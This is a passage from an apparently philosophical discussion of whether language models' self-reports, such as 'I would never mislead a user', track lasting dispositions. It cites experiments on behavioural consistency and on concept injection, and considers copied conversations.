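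The objection seems more serious for statements such as "I would never mislead a user", which concern many conversations. But the model's parameters persist across those conversations, and Blandfort and Pawar found that models differ reliably in their behaviour, at least on some evaluations. Such a statement can therefore be about something lasting, although the models' self-descriptions barely tracked it. Training a model on a record of its own behaviour improved some narrow predictions, but it also changed the behaviour, so the model partly described what it had been like before training.

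If being a subject requires consciousness, none of these experiments shows whether a language model is a subject, and Lindsey explicitly leaves that question open. A causal account of self-reports does not require an answer. Suppose an operator copies a conversation just after an injection and continues both copies. Each copy could correctly report the injection because its answer depends on it, regardless of which copy, if either, counts as the original.
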